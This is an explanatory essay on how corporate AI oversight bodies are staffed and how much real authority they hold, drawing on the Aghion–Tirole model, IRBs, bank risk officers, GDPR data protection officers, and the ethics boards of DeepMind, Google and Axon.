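# Volunteer and mandated staffing, and real authority, in internal AI oversight bodies

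## How a review body gets its members and its power

Companies that build or sell AI systems often ask an oversight body, a group whose members may be employees or outsiders, to review those systems for harm. They may call it a committee, board, office or team. In October 2020, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers at Google Cloud voted unanimously against a credit-scoring project for a financial firm, and Google turned the deal down, according to Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). Eighteen months earlier, Google had closed a council of eight outside experts after nine days. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* dates the council's start to 26 March 2019, and Google announced the closure on 4 April in a note added to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019).

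Both bodies could be called an "ethics board", but that label doesn't explain either outcome. Understanding what a body can do requires separate answers to four questions. How do its members join? Must projects pass through it? Are its conclusions advice or a veto, and who can overrule them? Who can cut or dissolve it?

### Four questions about a review body

Some members of a review body volunteer, while others are nominated by a manager or invited from outside. Some serve because of a position they already hold. A chief privacy officer, for example, might sit on any committee that deals with personal data. Others take a job that the company advertised or fill a post that the law requires the company to have.

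Review is compulsory when a rule sends certain projects to the body whether or not the team wants it. Without such a rule, the body sees only what teams choose to bring, and the teams with the most to hide have the least reason to bring their projects. But requiring review does not ensure that teams give it their attention. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation trying to introduce responsible-AI (RAI) reviews. One developer told them she would use the assessment templates only if someone made her. Another team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

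An advisory body gives a view that the decision-maker is free to ignore. A body with a veto can stop a project unless a named higher authority overrules it, though a veto that any vice-president can lift is close to advice. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which argues for vetoes over military uses of AI research, defines a veto as formal authority to halt further use or distribution. It requires triggers fixed in advance, a collective decision, a right of appeal and protection from retaliation. The definition is useful, but the paper's argument that vetoes work is weaker. With default settings, a toy model in the appendix puts the enforceable share of responsibility at about 13% for a chain of six actors without a veto, but it sets the share at 100% wherever a veto exists. The model therefore assumes that a formal veto is binding, which is the point in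 doubt. A veto's strength depends heavily on who has the last word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that among twelve AI developers with published safety rules, this is usually the chief executive, who in most cases keeps substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

All of these powers last only as long as the body does. Some bodies exist because a chief executive wants them, and that person can easily close them. Others are established by a charter, contract or statute that someone else would have to change. A company can also weaken a body without closing it, by leaving posts empty or moving the staff to product teams.

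A few invented cases show that the answers vary independently:

- An engineer at a photo-app company gives two hours a week to a release panel. A company rule bars any face-recognition feature that lacks the panel's signature, and only the chief executive can overrule it. The engineer is a volunteer with a veto.
- A bank employs twelve people in an AI ethics office, under a head whom the law requires it to appoint. Project teams consult the office when they like and may ignore what they hear. The office has salaries and a legal basis, and it can stop nothing.
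- At a hospital-software firm every project must go before a panel of outside professors, who write an opinion and then have no further part in the matter. Review is compulsory and the result is advice.
- A games company gives its full-time safety team a veto over every launch, and the finance director can abolish the team at the next budget.

### Volunteers and required posts

A volunteer member chooses to do reviews on top of another job, without a dedicated post and often without set-aside time or pay. This was a common arrangement in late 2019. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations and found that eleven gave time outside their official job. The other fifteen had official roles; eight had been hired from outside and seven had moved from other work within their organisation. The interviewees were found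 through personal recommendation, so the study gives a picture of what volunteering involved but is weak evidence of how common it was across the industry.

Volunteering could hurt an employee's career. One interviewee recalled that many volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance evaluations. Some put their promotion at risk to investigate models already on the way to release. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team had seen ethical concerns, but "more senior people" made the decisions. Still, volunteers sometimes had influence. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias on their own initiative.

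A job title is still weaker than a mandate, because a manager who creates a responsible-AI post can leave it vacant when the holder quits. Staffing is mandated when a charter, company rule, contract or law obliges the company to fill the post and resource it. Companies' own labels can blur this distinction. Nahar and colleagues use "RAI champion", a role title at Microsoft, for both self-motivated advocates and people in designated roles, so a count of champions does not show how many have working hours for the job.

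Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how a company should organise this work. Several groups wanted people at many levels to have a veto, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to investors and board members, and wanted no other consideration to override a decision to stop. The participants already had a strong interest in the subject. The economics of organisations helps explain why a company might refuse to grant such a veto, and why a review body without one can still often get the decisions it wants.

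### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, and the board has it over the top executives, yet each level often approves what the level below has prepared because the people below know more.

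Their model has a boss and a subordinate, who must choose one project or none from a list of at least three. At first the projects all look alike to both, but each can study the list. The boss has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. Raising either probability takes more effort, and a person whose study fails learns nothing. The boss's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth *b* to him and, on average, *αB* to her, where *α* is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how well his choice serves her interests.

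The boss has formal authority. With probability *E* she is informed and picks her own favourite project, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she is uninformed, the subordinate is informed with probability *e*, in which case he proposes his favourite and she approves it. His proposal therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

Her approval depends on the assumption that an uninformed boss prefers the subordinate's proposal to choosing blind. She will not guess, because some projects on the list would be very bad for her, and she will not refuse his favourite, because it is worth something to her on average. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case where even an uninformed boss gets some use from her formal authority. If one of the projects he might favour would lose her money, and he can prove which one it is, she can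 withhold approval until he shows her evidence that rules that project out.

### Routine cases and flagship launches

The same model can describe an advisory committee (the subordinate) and the executive who approves launches (the boss). The "projects" are then ways of handling a product, such as releasing it as is or with restrictions. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from a real company. The committee is good at its work (*e* = 0.8). The executive barely looks at routine cases (*E* = 0.1) but studies flagship launches closely (*E* = 0.9).

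| Who decides | Routine case | Flagship launch |
|---|---|---|
| The informed executive: *E* | 10% | 90% |
| The committee's proposal: (1 − *E*)*e* | 72% | 8% |
| Nobody is informed: (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) | 18% | 2% |

The committee's share falls from 72% to 8% only because the executive is attentive. Its members, charter and skill are the same in both columns.

The high *E* for flagship launches follows from the model. The boss studies until her marginal cost equals (1 − *αe*)*B*, so a larger *B* leads her to study more. The subordinate stops where his marginal cost equals (1 − *E*)*b*, so he studies less when she studies more, since she will probably replace his proposal. Holding *e* at 0.8 in both columns therefore favors the committee. If its marginal cost rises in proportion to *e*, and nothing else changes, *e* drops to about 0.09 on flagship launches and the committee decides fewer than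 1% of them. But reviewers may care most about the largest launches, in which case their *b* would be higher there too and they might work just as hard.

Advice may thus lose influence where the commercial stakes are highest, even if no one changes a rule or skips a procedure, and an outsider could easily miss this. Suppose that the executive and the committee, when both are informed, want the same thing in nine flagship launches out of ten. The company's decision will then match the committee's informed advice 91% of the time, although that advice settled only 8% of launches. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, then correcting for self-censorship, because people stop making proposals they expect to be rejected.

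If the committee had formal authority to decide, its choice would prevail whenever it was informed, which is 80% of the time for both routine cases and flagship launches. A veto would give it a little less power, since it can only block. But in the model, a boss delegates decisions that matter little to her or on which she trusts the subordinate, so a flagship launch is among the decisions she is least likely to delegate.

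A veto that can be overridden has a similar problem. In one arrangement Aghion and Tirole consider, a subordinate acts without prior approval, and his boss reverses him only when the gain exceeds the cost of doing so. If overruling a committee would cost a company $20 million in resignations and bad press, the company would let the committee block a $5 million contract but not a $500 million product.

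A subordinate tends to have more real authority when the boss supervises many units and can study each one less, or is in a hurry and may approve a proposal with a cursory check or none. But hurry may not help a review committee. The basic model has one subordinate, whereas an executive facing a launch date may have competing proposals from the committee and the product team. If the launch will go ahead unless somebody stops it, haste probably favours the product team.

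How members get their seats also affects *e* and *α*. A volunteer with no hours set aside finds study harder, which lowers *e*, and a funded post should raise it. A boss who picks the members can raise *α*. She then expects to like the committee's proposals and checks them less, so a hand-picked committee may have a good deal of real authority.

### Evidence for the model, and its omissions

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports a laboratory game built on this model, in which participants chose an effort level between 0 and 100 that set their percentage chance of learning what the projects were worth. The results matched the model's main predictions about direction but not its predictions about amounts. People with the right to decide worked harder than the model predicted, while between 30% and 50% of those without it made no effort, even though a little effort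 cost them almost nothing. Bosses who would have earned more by handing over the decision did so only about 40% of the time, and a dislike of being overruled seems to have been an important reason.

For an advisory body, these departures all point to a higher *E*, a lower *e* and a boss who keeps the decision. It is less clear how far they apply to a safety committee, because the participants were playing for money, while many reviewers chose the work because they care about it. A boss's involvement can also lead a subordinate to work harder, if her effort makes his more useful.

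The model also leaves out dismissal, publicity and law. In the model, the boss cannot punish an unwelcome proposal by abolishing the proposer's post. Real reviewers who fear for their jobs may soften their advice before anyone has to overrule it, and the company's records will then show little disagreement. A reviewer who can resign in public, or whose objections may reach a newspaper, can put pressure on a company to follow advice it has no formal duty to follow. The model also has no law limiting what the boss may choose. A statute can forbid a release until a particular person approves it, however well the executive knows the product, and can protect that person from dismissal.

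## Review bodies with legal force in medicine, banking and data protection

US rules require a review board to approve many studies with human subjects before they start. US banking rules require the largest banks to appoint a chief risk officer. EU data-protection law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer and forbids them to dismiss that person for doing the job. These arrangements all predate the legal duties on AI developers, and they give some idea of what a law can secure that a chief executive's promise cannot.

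### Institutional review boards

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that decides whether a study on human subjects may go ahead. US rules require IRB approval for most federally funded studies of this kind, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of the products it regulates.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires an institutional review board (IRB) to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. According to the text reproduced by HHS, the US health department, at least one member's main concerns must be scientific and at least one member's must be nonscientific. The board must also include a member with no tie to the institution, either directly or through family. Under one university's rules, *IRB Composition*, the provost appoints the members after consulting the executive council of the faculty senate.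 A board can therefore consist mostly of employees of the institution whose research it judges, chosen by one of that institution's senior officials.

The IRB's power is unusually strong. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, university officials may reject a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. No dean or president can therefore approve a study that the board has turned down, has not yet reached, or cannot agree on. HHS rules also require the board to have authority to suspend or terminate approval after the work begins if researchers depart from its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

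An institution also gains little by closing its board. The FDA's version of *IRB membership*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows for disbanding by requiring a report within 30 days when a board that has decided to disband stops reviewing research. But the researchers still need an IRB's approval for any study the rules cover, so they would have to find another board, which the institution might hope would be more lenient.

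Many IRB members are professors with other jobs, but the law requires the institution to fill the seats, so the staffing is mandated in that sense. The membership rule sets no salary or minimum hours. Universities often treat the work as part of a professor's committee duties, while commercial boards pay their reviewers. It is unclear how many members serve without pay or relief from teaching. The law permits a board of unpaid professors, whose veto would bind the university as firmly as a salaried board's.

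A binding veto is less useful if the people holding it do not understand what they are voting on. HHS has wording for findings that the members present at an IRB's meetings lacked the background and expertise to review the research before them. This suggests that the regulator is familiar with the problem, though it does not show how common the problem is. A board that cannot assess a study may approve whatever the researcher proposes. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board then keeps formal authority, while the researcher, as the better-informed subordinate, has real authority. The rule on varied backgrounds guards against narrow membership, but five people cannot be expert in every field that a large university studies.

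### Chief risk officers and bank losses

A chief risk officer oversees the risks a bank takes across all its businesses. The job resembles that of a safety head at an AI company, because traders and executives can earn large bonuses from risks whose losses appear only later. If the officer has real influence, banks with stronger risk functions should lose less in bad times.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested this on 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From company filings they built a yearly index out of six measures:

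- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

The researchers set the weights using principal component analysis, a statistical procedure, so that they did not have to judge which measure mattered most. They defined "tail risk" as the average loss on a bank's shares over its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% for the average bank.

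Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with about 11% lower tail risk and a return on assets 89% higher, relative to the sample average for those years, but Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the size of the crisis-year effects. From 1995 to 2010, the same rise was associated with a fall in tail risk of 5.4% across banks and 13.2% within individual banks over time. An average loss of 4.7% on the worst days would therefore become about 4.4% or 4.1%. These reductions are worthwhile, but a bank with strong controls could still lose a great deal.

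Having a chief risk officer explains little of this. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, including those that the crisis hit hardest. The banks differed much more in the officer's rank. Over the whole period, the officer was an executive in about 40% of the yearly observations and among the five best-paid people in about 21%. Ellul and Yerramilli consider the possibility that banks create the post only to please their supervisors and leave control of risk with traders and executives. Their results suggest that this isn't true of every bank, but the index measures status and board attention, not how often a risk officer stopped a trade.

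The case for crediting the officer weakens when the officer's relative pay is measured separately from the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, higher return on assets was associated mainly with the officer's pay, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee. In the longer data, neither measure on its own had a statistically significant link with tail risk in within-bank comparisons.

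It is also very hard to establish cause, because a cautious bank may avoid dangerous investments and give its risk officer a high rank without the rank affecting the investments. Some of the study's own evidence fits this explanation. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following decade, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Looking at changes within each bank removes the effect of a permanent culture of caution, but not the effect of a new chief executive who invests more cautiously and strengthens the risk function at the same time.

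Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by predicting each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. The predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk. The method works only if those other banks' changes affected a bank's later losses solely through its own risk function, but banks of similar size also share regulators and lines of business. Ellul and Yerramilli rightly claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole association. All of their data also predate the 2014 rule that set enhanced standards for large US banks, so the study covers posts that banks had largely chosen to create and provides little evidence about the effect of making them compulsory.

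### The vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed on 10 March 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. Laura Izurieta left the role on 29 April and stayed in a non-executive position until 1 October, according to the bank's proxy statement, quoted in Nongaap's *SIVB*. Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023) reports that her successor, Kim Olson, took over in December, and SVB (2023) announced the appointment on 4 January. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) describes the gap more carefully as a period without a full-time replacement, so someone may have covered part of the work.

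The law may not have required SVB to have a chief risk officer throughout the vacancy. The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY obliges banks above a size threshold to appoint one. SVB first came under that regulation's enhanced standards in July 2022, after its assets had passed $100 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure. The vacancy began before those standards applied and overlapped with them for roughly five months. The bank had known for some time that it was growing into the stricter category.

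SVB had itself started the talks that led to Izurieta's departure. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that management removed its chief risk officer over concerns about her experience and qualifications. That judgement may have been reasonable, but it gave the bank even more reason to have a replacement ready.

SVB's trouble with interest-rate risk began long before its risk officer post fell vacant, so the vacancy should not be blamed for the collapse. The Federal Reserve found that the bank had been breaching its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and the post was occupied for most of that time. In April 2022 the bank dealt with a breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits, which left the actual risk in place. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term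 earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. The Federal Reserve told SVB in a letter of 31 May 2022 that its board had not provided effective oversight (Federal Reserve, 2023). A risk officer in post that summer could have objected, but the management and board had already tolerated the problem for years.

SVB's supervisors were also slow. They did not lower its governance rating to "Deficient-1", a less than satisfactory grade, until August 2022, and spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems. SVB failed before they delivered it. A legal duty to fill a post has limited force if the regulator doesn't act before the company gets into trouble.

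### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives its reviewer, the data protection officer, far more personal protection. Article 37 requires an officer at public bodies, except courts acting as courts, and at organisations whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data such as health or criminal records. Under Article 38, the organisation must involve the officer in good time in every issue about personal data and provide the resources the work needs. It may not instruct the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

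Article 39 lists the officer's tasks, which include advising the organisation, monitoring its compliance and cooperating with the regulator. It does not give the officer a veto. An organisation that assesses the risks of a new use of data must seek the officer's advice, but it makes the decision itself. The post is therefore advisory, although its holder is protected. The officer's link with the regulator may add some weight to the advice, since the organisation knows that the regulator could later ask about it.

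The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *X-Fab Dresden* (2023) that a data protection officer may have a conflict of interests if they also hold a position that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. National courts must judge this case by case. The reasoning helps explain why the GDPR keeps the officer out of operational decisions, since an officer who had made them would be reviewing their own work. A power only to block a project would raise less of a conflict, but the law does not grant one. In *Leistritz* (2022), the court accepted that national law may protect officers from dismissal more strongly than the GDPR does. The GDPR bans dismissing officers for performing their tasks, but an employer can cite another reason unless national law prevents it.

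The best evidence on how this works in practice is the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The EDPB brings together Europe's privacy regulators, 25 of which took part. They collected 17,490 replies, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from the officers themselves. Organisations had a reason to describe themselves favourably, and their answers were more favourable than the officers'.

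| Average share of replies | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |
| Officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| Officer takes part in all data-protection issues | 27.9% | 20.8% |

Some of the gap may reflect differences between countries, because most regulators questioned either organisations or officers and only two questioned both. But the law requires organisations to involve the officer in every issue, and even their own figures fall short of that.

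In the typical country, fewer than half of the officers worked full-time in the role. Where regulators surveyed only the private sector, an average of 91% of replies said officers had enough resources, while the figure for the public sector was 66%. In the typical country, about 14% of respondents reported that the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which Article 38 forbids, and in eight countries the share was above 20%. Between 0% and 4.35% of respondents, depending on the country, reported that the officer had been dismissed or punished. These low figures are encouraging but limited evidence of independence, because an officer who avoids unwelcome advice is unlikely to be punished, and an organisation that has punished its officer is unlikely to tell a regulator.

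When the EDPB announced the results, it called them encouraging and said that organisations follow officers' opinions "quite well". This is limited evidence of influence, because an organisation may follow advice that matches what it already wanted to do, and the survey did not separate routine advice from objections to a profitable project. Records of why organisations depart from an officer's advice would settle the question, but in the typical country only about 35% of respondents said that the organisation always keeps them.

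Twelve organisations admitted to the EDPB that they had no data protection officer although the law required one, and at least one said its officer had quit and it could not find another. The true number is almost certainly higher. Regulators do enforce the rules on officers. In May 2022 the French authority ordered 22 municipalities to appoint one, and the Polish authority fined an organisation that had failed to involve its officer in handling data. A company that breaches Articles 37 to 39 can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

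### What the law secures in each case

The GDPR has the strongest staffing rules of the three. It requires a named officer with resources and protects that person from retaliation, yet part-time appointments and small public-sector budgets remain common. The banking rule secured a post at SVB, but nobody filled it for months. The IRB rules set the number and mix of members but leave their pay and hours to the institution.

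The ranking by power is almost the reverse. An IRB can stop a study even if its members are unpaid, whereas a data protection officer with a full-time salary and legal protection can only advise. A chief risk officer's power is somewhere in between and depends on rank, pay and the board's willingness to listen, most of which the bank controls.

The difference between these roles is clearest when they are vacant. If an IRB has too few members to act, the research is put on hold, so the institution has a strong reason to fill the seats. SVB carried on taking deposits and buying bonds after its chief risk officer left, and an organisation without a data protection officer can go on processing data until a regulator notices.

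## Boards of outside experts at DeepMind, Google and Axon, 2014–2022

In 2014, technology companies began to announce boards of outside experts, which no law required them to set up. The companies picked the members and in most cases could close the board whenever they liked. The ethics board at DeepMind, a London AI company, may have been an exception, because Google reportedly agreed to create it as a condition of buying DeepMind in January 2014.

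### DeepMind's ethics board and the terms of the sale

Google and DeepMind never published the terms of the sale, and for years DeepMind declined to name the board's members. According to later press accounts, the board met in August 2015 at the offices of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk, Google co-founder Larry Page and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended. No later meeting is publicly known. Page helped to run the company that the board was supposed to restrain, and within four months of the meeting Musk had helped to found OpenAI, a direct competitor of DeepMind.

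DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, including a legal structure of the kind that nonprofit organisations use. In April 2021 the co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff that the effort was over, according to Fudzilla (2021), a technology news site. A board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, who had moved to Google, already sat on it, and DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join. These executives could presumably stop a project, since they ran much of the company. But they were all insiders, and the 2014 condition was apparently meant as a check on people in their position.

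It is hard to see who could have enforced that condition. Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue over it. The founders had become Google employees, so they would have had to sue their own employer and risk the jobs that gave them influence over the technology. The other former shareholders had been paid and had little reason to fund a lawsuit. Even a willing claimant would have struggled to prove a loss from a committee's failure to meet. Members of the public, whom the board was meant to protect, could not read the terms.

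A contract could avoid some of these problems, for example by giving an outside trustee the right to sue or by making the buyer's licence to the technology lapse if the board stops meeting. Nobody outside the two companies can tell whether DeepMind's contract had such terms, but what happened to the board suggests that it did not.

The sale reportedly also barred military use of DeepMind's technology. In spring 2026 Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon that placed no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Turner, a research scientist there, resigned over the deal. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary published that July, calls the episode a cautionary tale because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that something like this would not happen. The wording of the sale contract remains secret,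 so it is unclear whether Google broke it.

If it did, Hassabis was the obvious person to object, since he had negotiated the sale and was running the unit. Turner had sent him a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered the Pentagon instead. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and Turner says nothing came of it. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). A founder's seniority can protect a promise only while the founder keeps that seniority and is willing to use it against their employer.

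### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind was far more open about the body that reviewed its health business. In February 2016 it announced DeepMind Health, which developed a hospital app called Streams, and a panel of nine independent reviewers. Suleyman chose the reviewers. He had not worked with any of them before, and he wrote that he wanted people "who could be angry and critical". The reviewers elected the former MP Julian Huppert as chair and set their own agenda. They were required only to publish an annual report.

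Members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel could not block a product or a contract, but they had unusual freedom to investigate. According to the panel's first report (2017), they had signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press whenever they wished. They had a secretariat and a budget of £50,000 a year, which they could spend on any expert they liked without asking DeepMind. When the first year's costs came to £59,315, DeepMind covered the difference. Members read unredacted contracts, and the security testers they hired went into the company's data centre.

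None of that money went to the reviewers, who were unpaid "as a marker of independence". Members whose employers would not donate their time soon struggled to do the work, and some were out of pocket. Huppert said the arrangement was unsustainable for some of them, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*. DeepMind agreed to pay each reviewer £6,157 a year, the same as a non-executive director in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). At that rate, the nine reviewers' time was worth about £55,400 a year, more than the panel's whole original budget.

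The new arrangement also gave the company more control over membership. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. DeepMind also asked for at least five working days' notice before reviewers published anything outside the annual report. The panel accepted both conditions. Neither was extreme, and the original selection had been even more informal, but a critical reviewer who wanted to be reappointed now had some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

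The most serious matter the reviewers faced arose before their panel existed. In October and November 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients so that DeepMind could test Streams. The reviewers commissioned an opinion from a law firm, which concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a "data processor" on the hospital's behalf. Any breach of data-protection duties during testing was therefore the hospital's legal responsibility, and the panel declined to comment further on it.

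The day before the panel published, the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act. The Commissioner agreed with the law firm about which organisation was legally responsible. Many patients wanted to know whether the records should have gone to DeepMind at all, and they got their answer from the regulator rather than the panel. The panel criticised the original data agreement for lacking clarity, but DeepMind and the hospital had already replaced it after critical coverage in *New Scientist* and elsewhere.

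Good access also helped only with questions the reviewers thought to ask. Quartz reported that Eileen Burbidge, one of the nine, told journalists the panel had not talked to DeepMind about how its plans for the Royal Free had changed over time. TechCrunch reported that DeepMind had at one stage sought ethical approval to apply AI to the patient data. Streams itself, however, used a standard NHS formula and no AI. Reviewers would have needed that history to judge why the company had wanted so many records.

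The panel had more success with smaller matters. Its testers found 11 security weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity, and a year later the panel was satisfied that DeepMind had dealt with them. DeepMind also continued to publish its contracts with hospitals, as the reviewers had recommended. These changes required little of the company, and it badly needed patients' trust, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened if the panel had opposed something profitable.

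The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked harder questions in its second report. It set out 12 principles, including ones on privacy, reasonable profit and competition, and DeepMind Health agreed to let the panel judge it against them. The panel pressed the company to explain how it would make money and warned that hospitals could become locked into its systems. It also noticed that the company had promised on its website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", although a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel thought there were good security reasons for using it, but wanted the company to explain the promise in plain language.

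Above all, the reviewers asked whether Alphabet, the parent company of both Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to break its promises. The law would still bind the company, but many of its commitments went beyond what the law required. The reviewers recommended finding ways to keep those commitments in force despite a change of chief executive or a decision by the owners.

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018), in *Scaling Streams with Google*, announced that the Streams team would join Google. When TechCrunch asked whether the reviewers would continue, a spokesperson replied that the panel had been a structure for DeepMind Health "as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global effort. Research Professional News reported that the panel was to be wound up. DeepMind had brought in three new reviewers that year. The owners moved the product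 outside the panel's remit, so nobody had to overrule the panel.

### Google's external council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced in March 2019 and closed nine days later, was weaker than the health panel. It had no power to decide anything. Google picked all eight members, who were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as military work, authoritarian governments' use of AI and unequal outcomes for different groups, according to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019). Even if every meeting had lasted a full day, the council would have had four days to consider the AI work of one of the world's largest companies.

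The council never got that far, because two of the appointments caused an immediate row. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics objected to her public statements about transgender people and immigration. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and her appointment revived an argument from the previous year, when thousands of Google employees had protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, resigned from the council on 30 March. On 1 April employees published a petition calling for James's removal, and about 2,500 of them signed it. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

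The simplest explanation is that Google chose the wrong people. Google had a reasonable case for including a prominent conservative, since its products affect people of all political views and many US politicians already suspected it of bias. But it had not consulted the staff whose work the council would discuss, and seems to have been unprepared for their reaction. On this view, a more carefully chosen council might have lasted.

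Others put more weight on the council's lack of power. Google could have removed James and carried on with the remaining members, or waited for the argument to die down. It had little reason to do either, because no project was waiting for the council's approval and Google still had its internal review panels. The members also had little reason to put up with the controversy, since by leaving they would lose only the chance to give advice four times a year.

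The choice of members seems to explain the crisis, and the lack of power explains why Google found it easiest to close the council. A veto would have made the council harder to close but also worsened the quarrel over its members, since staff who did not want James to advise Google would hardly have wanted her to control its launches. The health panel's members attracted no comparable protest, and the company still closed the panel when it became inconvenient, so a better choice of people might only have delayed the council's closure.

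### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The company chose the members, who included academics, civil-liberties advocates and people with police experience, and it was free to ignore their advice. It followed the advice at first, agreeing in 2019 not to put face recognition on body cameras after the board recommended against it. The technology was then too unreliable for the job, as the company acknowledged, so Axon probably gave up little by agreeing.

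The board's advice was less welcome in 2022, when Axon wanted to test a drone armed with a Taser. The members voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial with police. A few weeks later, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings, and suggested stationing them in schools. The plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected, and members had pleaded with the company not to announce it.

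Nine members then resigned together and published their reasons. Smith paused the project within days of announcing it and described the school drone as an idea still a long way from being a product.

### Resignation as leverage

The Axon members seem to have achieved more by resigning than by voting. Smith had ignored their advice and private appeals, but he gave way when the dispute became a public embarrassment. Many other people were criticising the plan that week, so the resignations may not have been the only cause, but they probably mattered a good deal because Axon had presented the board as evidence that it took ethics seriously.

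Axon's drone had no customers and was years from sale, so the company lost little by pausing it. Consistent with Aghion and Tirole's model, nine resignations might have had no effect on a product that already brought in a large share of the company's revenue. A threat to resign also works best if the boss believes it in advance. Smith may have doubted that so many members would resign, or underestimated how bad the resignations would look.

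Members can use their power to resign only once. After nine members resigned in June 2022, they had no say in what Axon built, and the company later created a new advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, a use the old board had advised against in 2019. Face recognition had improved by then, and Axon might have overruled the old board anyway, but it no longer had to worry that those members would resign.

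Outside experts usually have another job and lose little by leaving, so they can threaten to resign more credibly than most employees, who would give up their salaries and their influence over the product. But when experts resign, the company loses only their names and advice, whereas it may find employees' labour hard to replace.

In early 2026, when Turner was trying to change Google's policy on government contracts, he judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but might listen if about ten very hard-to-replace people were ready to leave. He hoped Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, might be enough on his own. He and a few friends collected about 250 signatures in a day or two, mostly from Google DeepMind staff, on a petition asking Dean to stop any military deal that crossed certain lines.

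Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a rival AI company that had refused the Pentagon's terms. Turner, who warns that readers cannot check his claims about private conversations, doubts that Dean used his position to stop Google's own deal. Google signed about two months after the petition, and Turner resigned too late to affect the decision. Dean left in August 2026, but to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios. The theory that a few irreplaceable people could have stopped the deal remains untested, since none of them is known to have threatened to leave over it.

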